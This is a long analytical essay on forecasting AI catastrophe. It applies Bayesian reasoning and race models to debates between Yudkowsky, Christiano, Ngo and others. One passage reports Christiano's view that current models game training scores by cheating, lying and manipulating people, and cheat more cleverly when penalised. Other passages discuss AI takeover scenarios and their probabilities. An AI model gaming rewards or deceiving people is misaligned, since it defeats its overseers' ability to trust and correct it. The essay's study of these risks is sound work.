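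In the last two rows, someone who thinks alignment would take 400 years on average starts with a 91% chance that AGI comes first, and the same change in dates adds only about five points. Shorter timelines should therefore cause the largest updates in people who think alignment is difficult but feasible, like Bengio, and small ones in people who think it is nearly hopeless. Yudkowsky is in between. He believes humanity could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, so he thinks time matters a great deal, but a two-year delay hardly helps. With *S* at 100 years, adding two years to an average wait of 15 years for AGI lowers the chance that it comes first by only about one and a half points.

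Even if the race is lost, catastrophe may be avoided. In August 2019 Christiano listed several other ways things might turn out well (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*): there may be no serious problem, people may cope by trial and error, or they may decline to build a system that would destroy everything they value. If an AGI that arrives first leads to catastrophe one time in five, shortening the timeline from 40 years to 15 raises the probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 15%. If such an AGI nearly always leads to catastrophe, as Yudkowsky thinks, the probability rises by the full 23 points.

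The exponential assumption is also odd for research, because it means that thirty years of work bring alignment researchers no closer to an answer. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in the 2021 chat that even after a miraculous insight, the work would take some minimum amount of time. If alignment takes exactly 30 years and AGI still arrives at random, the chance that AGI comes first is 1 − *e*^(−30/*A*), and cutting *A* from 40 to 15 raises it from 53% to 86%. Under this assumption, shorter timelines raise the risk even more than in the simple model.

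### Whether safety research speeds up too

Both calculations leave the pace of alignment research unchanged when AGI comes closer. But researchers may learn faster once they have capable systems to study. Because only the ratio of the two waits matters, *S* must also fall by five-eighths, from 40 to 15, to make the race even again.

Christiano emphasised this in the 2019 interview. He expected that as systems became more powerful, people would see evidence of whether models behave well only to gain trust, how they generalise, and whether simple supervision catches their mistakes. If an obvious method failed, researchers would learn which parts of the problem were hard. He described the common view among machine-learning researchers as a looser version of the same idea, in which problems will come up and people will probably solve them. He also noted that researchers can fail several times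 at a technical problem and still solve it after ten years of effort.

MIRI's 2017 statement contains a further argument for the objection, though MIRI did not use it that way. If AGI comes soon, it is more likely to resemble current machine-learning systems, so researchers have a better idea of what they need to align. Bengio similarly says that when he thought human-level AI was very distant, he assumed it would work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safeguards for it.

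The pessimists reply that the useful period for study will be too short. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected competitors to be between three months and two years behind the first group to build AGI, and he thought aligning it would take longer. He also expected almost everything needed to copy a system to be public by the time it was obviously about to reach AGI. He described the remaining time as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing results, which brings them status and higher salaries but leaves everyone with less time.

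According to Christiano, MIRI also replied that doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all, and that a large organisation in a hurry will struggle to add even one difficult step to everything else it has to get working. Christiano did not see how this justified a very high probability of failure.

Yudkowsky's two years start when somebody has built AGI, while Christiano's argument also covers the weaker systems that come before it. By late 2026, researchers had been working with models at or above GPT-4's level for more than three years. Whether that period counts as time to prepare depends on how much of what they learn will carry over to AGI, and Yudkowsky expects little of it to.

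Christiano has not been reassured by what researchers have learned from these systems. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises three public lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes is reliable yet. This resembles behaviour he said in 2019 that he would watch for.

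So capable systems have clearly helped researchers find problems faster, but shortening *S* requires finding solutions faster, and nobody has measured whether that is happening. The objection does show that an earlier date for AGI doesn't necessarily raise the risk. It would be more reassuring if the person who argued it carefully in 2019 now thought that alignment research was keeping up.

AI could also do much of the alignment research itself. In 2019 Christiano hoped that each generation of systems would help people align the next. But the same systems can speed up work on capabilities. If they make both kinds of research three times as fast, *A* and *S* both fall to a third, and the chance that AGI comes first stays the same. Automation helps only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to use it for capabilities, and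 they can usually test whether capabilities have improved, which is harder to do for alignment.

### Where timelines stand in late 2026

The measurement forecasters use most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this "time horizon" at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

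METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the strongest models reliably. The doubling time is also uncertain. The January table put it at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and later estimates are around four months. If the horizon is 16 hours, reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take between three and four more doublings, or ten months at the fastest of these rates and almost two years at the slowest. A model that completes a month-long software task half the time may still be unable to run a research group.

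Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the early end. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs take over coding in 2027. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. He then brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. Even among people who expect AGI soon, then, timelines have moved in both directions.

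Some of the later forecasts come from a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey also used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. As of July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.

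Christiano has become one of the more alarmed forecasters. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Infobae, 2026, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*). By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and people can no longer stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition does not require extinction.

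His reasons are mostly recent and mostly concern the speed of AI progress. On a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Over two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, but he said that the data behind this were weak and that any figure for the risk was subjective. Some of the best evidence is private. Infobae reports his account that three METR researchers spent weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but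 could not publish the results.

The spread of dates makes a large difference in the race model. In an exponential distribution, the average wait is about 1.44 times the median, so the experts' median date of 2050 implies an average wait of about 35 years from 2026, and the Metaculus date implies about nine. If alignment takes an average of 40 years, AGI comes first 54% of the time with the experts' date and 82% with the Metaculus date. The comparison is rough because the two surveys define AGI differently, but people who agree on how hard alignment is could still disagree this much about the risk.

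## How much alarm the arrival of deep learning can justify

In the race model, progress in deep learning greatly raises the risk estimate of someone who had expected AGI to be distant, but barely raises that of someone who had always expected it soon. The other three reasons also depend on prior expectations, because even very bad news should barely change the estimate of someone who had already allowed for it. In 2007 Yudkowsky taught his readers a rule about this, "conservation of expected evidence", which limits how far the arrival of deep learning can fairly raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

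### Averaging over what might have happened

A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after seeing each possible result, weighted by how likely they think that result is.

Suppose that in 2008 a forecaster gave AGI a 60% chance of being opaque, meaning that nobody could read its design, and a 40% chance of being readable. She put the chance of catastrophe at 80% with opaque AGI and 50% with readable AGI. Her overall estimate should then have been

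P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Her estimate rises by 12 points to 80% if she learns that AGI will be opaque, and falls by 18 points to 50% if she learns that it will be readable. The fall is larger but less likely, and the two balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities (0.6 × 12 = 0.4 × 18). *Conservation of Expected Evidence* stresses that the rule covers the size of an update as well as its direction.

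Now suppose she would have reported bad news either way. She says 80% on learning that AGI will be opaque, because nobody can check an opaque AI. If it had turned out readable, she would have said 75%, because engineers who can read an AI can also improve it quickly. Both figures are above her starting estimate of 68%, and their weighted average is 78%. So either she should have started at 78%, in which case learning that AGI is opaque adds only two points, or one of her two answers is wrong. Neither argument is silly by itself, and a listener who hears only one of them cannot spot the problem. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described an extreme case in 1631, in which a virtuous life counted as proof of witchcraft just as a wicked one did, because witches supposedly pretended to be good.

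People seldom commit to two opposite answers this openly. More often they wait for an event and then choose the description that suits them. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about an example in one of the conversations MIRI published in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected governments to handle AGI badly, and pointed to the American regulators who stopped hospitals from running their own Covid tests. Ngo answered that someone could also conclude from the pandemic that governments will restrict new technology at enormous cost to avoid a small risk. He didn't endorse this conclusion, but he thought Yudkowsky's view "cherrypicks pessimistic interpretations". Yudkowsky replied that such governments would have agreed on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and they had not. This is a good reply, but a fair assessment has to include the lockdowns as well as the testing rules. When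 Ngo asked what would have predicted the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them at all.

Someone can follow the rule and still become more worried several years in a row. Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report Soares had answered in 2021, thinks people who consider AI doom unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, so steadily growing worry is a warning sign for them. But he accepts that some sensible views predict growing worry. For example, suppose each year's news has a 90% chance of raising someone's estimate by 2 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 18. The expected change is zero, yet there is a 66% chance of four bad years in a row, which would add only 8 points. Large rises are harder to justify. Carlsmith points out that nobody should expect, with more than 50% confidence, that their probability will later double. By the same reasoning,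 they should give it at most a 25% chance of quadrupling.

### The size of the shift

The rule also leads to a formula for how much alarm the news of opaque AGI can justify. Let *r* be the earlier probability that AGI would be readable, *H* the risk with opaque AGI and *L* the risk with readable AGI. The estimate was (1 − *r*)*H* + *rL* before the news and is *H* afterwards, so

shift = *H* − [(1 − *r*)*H* + *rL*] = *r* × (*H* − *L*).

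The increase in the estimated risk of catastrophe is the probability that AGI would have been readable, multiplied by the difference in risk between unreadable and readable AGI. For the forecaster, this is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. Other starting beliefs give very different results.

| Earlier chance of readable AGI | Risk if opaque | Risk if readable | Shift on learning "opaque" |
|---|---|---|---|
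| 40% | 80% | 50% | +12 points |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | +1.5 points |
| 40% | 80% | 75% | +2 points |
| 90% | 95% | 65% | +27 points |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | −4 points |

The arrival of deep learning should make someone much more alarmed only if they had seen a real chance that AGI would be readable and they think readable AGI would be much safer. Someone who was almost certain in 2008 that AGI would be opaque may be right that opacity makes catastrophe 30 percentage points more likely. But they learned almost nothing new when deep learning arrived, so they had no reason to become much more alarmed.

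The last row is included because people dispute whether trained networks or hand-designed AIs are safer. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human values form on principles not very different from those behind deep learning. If he is right, a trained network might acquire values in roughly the way a person does, and a hand-designed AI could be riskier. The news that AGI will be opaque would then be mildly reassuring.

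The formula also works for timelines, with "distant" in place of "readable". In the simple race model, cutting the average wait for AGI from 40 years to 15 raised the chance that AGI comes before alignment from 50% to 73%. Someone who had given the longer wait an 80% chance, and who thinks catastrophe follows if AGI comes first, should raise their estimate of catastrophe by 0.8 × 23, or about 18 percentage points. For people who expected AGI to be far off, as Hinton and Bengio did, shorter timelines can justify more alarm than opacity does.

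### From 68% to 95%

Another way to measure evidence is by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the example of a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the patient's odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

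In the forecaster's case, AGI is opaque in 71% (0.48 / 0.68) of the futures that end in catastrophe and 37.5% (0.12 / 0.32) of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so learning that AGI is opaque raises her odds on catastrophe from 2.125:1 to 4:1, which is again 80%.

To reach 95%, the bottom of Soares's range, she would need odds of 19 to 1 and therefore a ratio of about 9. If she still gave readable AGI a 40% chance, she could get that ratio from opacity alone only by believing that a readable design removed most of the danger, with the risk at 95% for opaque AGI and 27.5% for readable AGI.

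It is hard to attribute that belief to Yudkowsky, who doubts that warnings found inside a network would save many people. In another of the 2021 conversations, with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, he said that clearer evidence of that kind "will not help us", though he also imagined replacing today's networks with something "more alignable". He evidently thinks the design matters, but almost everything he has written about the difficulty of alignment implies a risk far above 27.5%, even for an AGI whose internal workings people could read.

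Percentage points can understate an update for someone who is already very pessimistic. Suppose a person puts the risk at 99% with opaque AGI and 90% with readable AGI, and initially gives readable AGI a 40% chance. Learning that AGI will be opaque raises their overall estimate from 95.4% to 99%, less than four points, but cuts the chance of survival from 4.6% to 1%. The likelihood ratio is almost 5. So a convinced pessimist can consistently say that deep learning made the outlook several times worse, if they mean that survival became several times less likely. But presenting deep learning as the main reason for the 99% would be misleading, because this person's estimate was already above 95% without it.

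### One discovery counted four times

The forecaster can combine weaker reasons to reach a ratio of 9 only if each reason is still as informative after she has allowed for the others. If unreadable weights, missing goals, simple methods and shorter timelines met this condition and each multiplied her odds by 1.9, the four together would take her from 68% to about 96%. But these reasons overlap heavily.

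Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the theorem, has an example of the mistake. People try to work out whether two acquaintances who have visited a museum and a workplace together are attracted to each other. They treat each visit as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12, and so multiply the odds by 12 twice. But two people who go to a museum together for reasons other than attraction are more likely than a random pair to visit a workplace together, so the combined update is much too strong. Spam filters that treat every word in a message as independent evidence often produce absurdly extreme odds for the same reason.

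Unreadable weights and missing goals are overlapping problems, because anyone who could fully read an AI's weights could also find its goal. The overlap is only partial, since an AI might keep its goal in a readable file while the rest of it was opaque. Suppose the forecaster's 60% probability of opaque AGI is split into 10% for AGI with such a file and 50% for AGI without one. Suppose also that the file makes opaque AGI as safe as readable AGI, with a 50% risk of catastrophe. For the average risk from opaque AGI to be 80%, the risk without the file must then be 86%.

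Learning that the weights are unreadable raises her estimate from 68% to 80%, and then learning that there is no file either raises it to 86%. If she treated the two facts as unrelated, she would count the same unreadability twice and reach 92%. The discovery that nobody can find the goal, taken alone, would have moved her from 68% to 86%, which multiplies her odds by about 2.9, and she would then multiply them by another 1.9 for the unreadable weights. The missing file does deserve some weight of its own, but it should multiply her odds by only about 1.5 once she knows the weights are unreadable.

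The success of simple methods and shorter timelines are also overlapping reasons for alarm. MIRI's staff moved their AGI forecasts earlier in 2017 partly because AlphaGo had needed so few new ideas. Someone who becomes more alarmed because AGI takes little insight, and again because it will come soon, is partly reacting to the same fact twice. The lack of insight is also a large part of why nobody can read the weights.

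All four reasons describe what happens when developers build powerful AI by running gradient descent on very large networks. So it is safer to make a single comparison, between the risk if AGI comes from deep learning and the risk if it comes another way or much later, and to use the four reasons only to explain the difference.

### Ngo on being surprised

So far, the forecaster has kept the same theory of AI while learning which kind of AI had arrived. Ngo argued in 2021 that the arrival of deep learning should also have made pessimists trust the theory less.

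Ngo objected to Yudkowsky's reliance on abstract ideas. In the 2000s the central one had been recursive self-improvement. By 2021 it was consequentialism, the idea that a sufficiently capable AI will choose its actions by predicting their results and steering towards the ones it wants. Ngo agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. But recursive self-improvement had also looked like the key to the future of AI, and then systems became powerful without it.

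Ngo argued that Yudkowsky must also assume, to get from consequentialism to extinction, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. He thought a surprising revolution in AI would make this assumption harder to believe, even for someone with no idea what the revolution will be. In his view, if people in 2008 had been told only that one was coming, they should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI.

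Yudkowsky said that deep learning had changed his mind a good deal, but he drew a different lesson from it. In 2008 he looked for the strongest argument against Hanson, who expected slow progress, and settled on recursive self-improvement. He missed the more ordinary possibility that people would make progress by putting 10,000 specialised chips to work on a problem. He compared this to making an argument, which may be sound, about how an app will cope with a million users when the company is about to fail because it cannot hire programmers. He described his mistake as making "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", and insisted that this differs from making a wrong argument about the right one.

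Ngo answered that relying on an unstated premise, that nothing else would happen first, turned a correct argument into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises. He had said earlier that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways.

But he did not accept that this should make him more hopeful. He thought another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible, but he compared expecting one with exactly the right benefits to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had come up 37. He had already allowed for a "miracle" of some unknown kind, and he asked why it should come from a flaw in consequentialism in particular. When Ngo pressed him for the probability that a miracle would save humanity, he put it below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

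He also said Ngo had misread his old claim, which was that recursive self-improvement would take AGI far beyond human level once it was capable enough, not that it would get AI to human level. Deep learning had not tested that claim, because no AI had yet reached the point where it applied.

### How far each argument goes

Both arguments are partly right, and a numerical example helps to separate their effects. Suppose someone thinks an abstract theory has an 80% chance of being a good guide to advanced AI. They put the risk of catastrophe at 95% if it is and 40% if it is not, for an overall estimate of 84%. Then deep learning arrives, which was twice as likely to happen if the theory was a poor guide as if it was a good one. The odds on the theory drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the overall estimate falls to about 77%. If the opacity of the new systems then multiplies the odds of catastrophe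 by 1.9, the estimate rises to about 86%, so two sizeable effects leave it only two points higher than at the start.

Trust in the theory should fall below 80% only if the deep learning revolution was more likely if the theory was a poor guide than if it was a good one. Yudkowsky's reply amounts to saying that the revolution was equally likely either way. That works for the claim that an AGI would improve itself rapidly once it was smart enough and out of control, because a theory about what happens after that point gives no reason to expect one route to it over another.

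The reply does not defend Yudkowsky's other guesses from 2008, about how many insights AGI needed and how little computing power mattered. A claim about what an uncontrolled AGI would do also does not establish how likely people are to build one and lose control of it. A 95% estimate needs the further premise that Yudkowsky conceded, so some of Ngo's discount must apply to the estimate. The discount may be small, because deep learning also surprised Hanson and many people with no theory of AI, and an event that surprises nearly everyone is weak evidence against any one theory.

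Yudkowsky told Shah that when people work with powerful forces, bad surprises are more common than good ones. An engineer who is wrong about a rocket doesn't usually find that it flies better than planned. He said a good reasoner should allow for this in advance by being pessimistic enough that good surprises come as often as bad ones. This agrees with conservation of expected evidence, and it is a fair warning to anyone who thinks uncertainty must be comforting. But a rocket fails unless nearly everything goes right, and people disagree about whether the same is true of human survival. To illustrate his disagreement with Yudkowsky, Shah described an uncharitable view, which he did not claim was true, that Yudkowsky and Soares have a "Murphy bias" and assume the worst will happen unless somebody has an ironclad argument for safety. Shah's own position was that he could usually agree that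 a guarantee of safety required solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that everyone would almost certainly die if one went unsolved.

An estimate near 95% can also fall much further than it can rise. If someone is that confident because of the theory, losing some trust in it will usually lower their estimate, unless they would have been just as alarmed without it.

Ngo therefore asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions the theory had made, to judge how well supported it was. Yudkowsky offered everyday ones, such as that people want some things more than others and that they will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that any theory can make such easy predictions. An observation that rival theories predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favors none of them over the others.

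Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples anyone has of processes resembling general intelligence, so people must reason from facts they already know. Someone who refuses to do this will rely on a different theory without admitting it. He is right that, mathematically, old facts count as much as new ones. Ngo accepted that old facts count, but worried that people easily convince themselves that a favourite theory fits what they have already seen. He later explained that he asks for predictions, much as he would ask for a bet, to distinguish a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

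The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* discusses a common charge against Yudkowsky, that recent developments clearly call for an update in one direction, whatever its exact size. It questions the notion of updating behind such charges, and its title suggests that the difficulty lies in understanding the hypotheses. Using deep learning's success as evidence requires knowing how probable it was under Yudkowsky's theory and under rival theories. If his theory gave no such probability, neither he nor his critics can show how far he should have updated.

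## What pessimists wrote before deep learning won

Yudkowsky complained about opaque AI in essays from 2008, almost four years before the Toronto network won the 2012 image contest, so he cannot have invented the complaint to fit later events. The essays don't give a probability that AGI would come from neural networks, so readers cannot tell from them how much deep learning's success should have changed his views.

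Even if pessimists complained about opacity early on, it may not have been the real cause of their alarm. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that the reason people give for rejecting an idea is often one they found afterwards. Critics told him to come back with a PhD, but he doubted that a PhD would change their minds. Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, had spent six years writing up the technical details and earning a PhD, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, Drexler's critics did not change their minds. Similarly, if opacity was a real cause of the pessimists' alarm, their early writings should treat AI that people understand as considerably safer.

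### Building a mind without understanding it

The next day Yudkowsky published *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which opens with a conversation he remembered having with a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad." He said that even if someone managed to build an AI that way, they could not predict that it would turn out well, and for all they knew it would slaughter orphans.

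He then listed five plans for AI that he thought attracted people because they required no understanding of intelligence:

- run the best neural networks on a computer that matches the brain's speed;
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet;
- type in an enormous number of common-sense facts;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
- evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

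He was sure that copying the brain and simulating evolution would eventually work, though simulating evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He did not claim that the other three approaches would work.

Yudkowsky's objection to opacity extended beyond neural networks. He also objected to Cyc, the database that Hanson favoured, even though typing in facts by hand is as close to hand-written AI as anything on the list. His reason was the same in both cases: the builders didn't understand intelligence. He wrote that supporters of neural networks had spent years cataloguing the faults of logical AI but never made this criticism, because it applied to them too.

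In a discussion with readers that month, he said people could reach AI either by accumulating engineering experiments or through insight. He thought both should be possible, since natural selection had built humans without any insight. But people could know that an AI was friendly only if they had built it through insight, and he suspected that "the proportion of worlds that survive the first type of AI development is tiny". Deep learning is a good example of that first type, which makes this the clearest sign that his earlier views had already determined the direction of his later update.

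One reader answered that humans are themselves minds built without insight, and are mostly friendly to one another. Yudkowsky generally replied to such arguments that everyone's imagination is confined to "the tiny human dot in mind-design space". People have only met minds from one small region, so the kindness of those minds is weak evidence about the rest. This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that a system trained on human writing would fall outside that region. Neither of them raised the possibility of such a system.

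People still argue over whether he also predicted that neural networks would fail. His defenders point out that he didn't deny that they solve problems, and objected only that nobody knew how. His critics cite his comparison, later in the conversation, to building a flying machine, which he said is hard if all you know is that birds magically fly. He said you need a concept of aerodynamic lift. One critic answered that the Montgolfier brothers flew their balloons while believing that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted them. In December 2012, a reader in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that machine learning already produced algorithms that beat other methods even though nobody understood them.

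The critics are right that he sounded very doubtful. This mistake makes his later alarm easier to justify because, under the rule of fair updating, the success of opaque methods should change the views of someone who expected them to fall short of AGI more than the views of someone who expected them to succeed.

### Smiles and tanks

In *Magical Categories*, published in August 2008, Yudkowsky argued that learned goals would go wrong. He was criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into smarter machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky had said that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by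 a molecular picture.

Yudkowsky thought this missed the difficulty, which he illustrated with a story he admitted might not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100 photographs, and it classified every one correctly. But the Pentagon found it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

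Even many labelled examples can leave a vast number of possible rules that fit them. Suppose every picture is a three-by-three grid of black or white squares. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels 100 of the pictures, 412 remain unlabelled, and about 10¹²⁴ ways of sorting them fit all the labels. Yudkowsky's example used black-and-white pictures 256 squares on a side, for which the numbers are far larger. The learner needs some built-in bias to choose among the rules that fit, and that bias may not match what its makers intended. Networks favour simple functions, so the count exaggerates the danger, but that bias would not obviously exclude the smiley faces.

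He added that the AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Even if it had learned exactly which expressions people call smiles, it could, once superintelligent, fix a human face into a permanent smile and copy it endlessly. His argument is close to pessimists' current complaint about goals learned in training, and the CoinRun experiment demonstrated a mild version of the problem thirteen years later.

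Yet the same essay weakens the claim that a written goal would have been much safer. Yudkowsky wrote that a solution must go beyond both learning from labelled examples and written definitions. The meaning of "good" depends on cases nobody has imagined yet, so a programmer could not put it into either a definition or a training set.

Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point about written instructions in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that programming an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system, would be a mistake because it would fix the means instead of the end, and the AI could not reconsider the decision as it learned more. Its makers could have read every line of such a program and still failed. By contrast, an AI built before Copernicus need not have kept believing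 that the Sun orbits the Earth, provided that its programmers understood inference better than they understood astronomy. He wanted makers to understand reasoning well enough for the AI to correct their errors.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, his response to the chapter, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. The correction does little to help Hibbard's proposal, because any method that learns what a smile is from labelled examples has the same problem. But it does confirm that Yudkowsky's fear did not depend on neural networks.

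In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, which he said people in the 1950s had thought might work. In 2016, DeepMind reported that one of the networks in the first AlphaGo, choosing moves without lookahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Learned categories were more useful than he had suggested, although the best programs also relied on search. Whether language models have refuted the essay's point about human values is a separate dispute.

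### Whether understood AI would have been good news

In the disaster Yudkowsky described most often before deep learning, a small team in a basement had deep insights that let it build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This scenario involved no opaque network, and he still pictured it when he and Hanson debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Such a team would understand intelligence better than anyone else alive, but its AI could still kill everybody.

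As Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position in December 2008, people had to design a theoretically clean AI whose values they could predict with almost the certainty of proof, find good values to put into it, and then persuade AI developers to adopt the combination. A clean design would meet only the first requirement, so a team that stopped there would have a machine it could understand but with the wrong goal.

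Understanding how a program works could even add a danger. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen replies to Yudkowsky and quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Developers who can read a program are more likely to make that mistake than developers who know they can't.

In 2008, Yudkowsky listed Cyc's method of writing facts by hand among the ways to avoid understanding, so he would not have been reassured if it had won. It would have been good news if a real theory of intelligence had won instead, but that would only have made success possible, not likely.

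The pessimists also make an exception for one kind of opaque mind, a copied human brain. In a 2021 discussion, Bensinger said that accurate, fast-running copies of human brains were among the more plausible technologies that could save the world, because they could do a lot of research quickly. He thought an AGI only as well aligned as a human would remove nearly all of the world's existential risk. Nobody can read a copied brain, at least at first, but people have good reason to expect it to care about roughly what the original cared about. Hanson had argued in 2008 that modelling AI on such copies would make its values more likely to match ours. In his 2014 book, Bostrom thought that AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person might be especially unsafe.

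The pessimists mainly feared opacity in a mind whose values people had no other reason to trust, rather than opacity on its own. The old dispute over whether networks learn human-like values therefore matters more to the first reason for alarm than it seems, because a network that reliably acquired such values would be more like the copied brain than like the system Yudkowsky warned about.

### How much readable AI they expected

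Even the AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build would have learned most of what it knew. In December 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't roughly what happens with a human baby. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that it would start with substantially less built in. Programmers would supply basic reasoning abilities, such as updating on evidence, and the AI would learn the rest. Someone reading the finished program might have understood how it learned and still had an enormous amount of learned material to work through.

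Other writings from MIRI allowed for both kinds of AI. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists many paths to AGI, including imitating the brain with neural networks or evolutionary algorithms, and approximating a formal model of perfect intelligence. In a 2013 piece on transparency in safety-critical systems, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that logical methods were commonly thought to be usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, but that statistical methods were more widely used. So MIRI knew before most of deep learning's successes that the field was not moving towards designs that were easy to inspect.

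Its hopes for a readable AGI depended more on its own plans than on the field. In a video that appeared in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build one. Somebody had to do it, he said, and "'Someone' is us." If he thought the project would probably succeed, he must also have thought readable AGI fairly likely. But he may have seen the project as a long shot worth trying, and we can't tell from the statement which he believed.

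By 2016 MIRI was ranking the alternatives more explicitly. Soares told potential donors that the organisation was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed methods with a better theoretical basis than the machine learning of the day. He described the designs that people could align as a small, narrow target in a very wide space. A colleague said that MIRI's new agenda on machine-learning systems assumed "a relatively pessimistic scenario", in which AGI might be near and AI would not be much more principled than modern deep learning. That scenario includes two of the pessimists' four reasons, and a MIRI researcher had called it pessimistic before language models became impressive.

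But the colleague added that good outcomes still seemed possible in some pessimistic scenarios like this one, and was "somewhat optimistic" about that. Probably no one at MIRI would put it that way today. The statement is also less of an advance prediction than the 2008 essays, because deep learning had already been winning contests for four years when it was made.

In the discussion under *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*, a critic said MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. Bensinger agreed that it had, in two ways. First, Yudkowsky had expected some approach other than hand-written logic or neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI had tried to invent designs that people could align, because it believed nobody could align deep learning as it stood. Bensinger said MIRI thought this would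 probably fail, but that the possible benefit justified the attempt.

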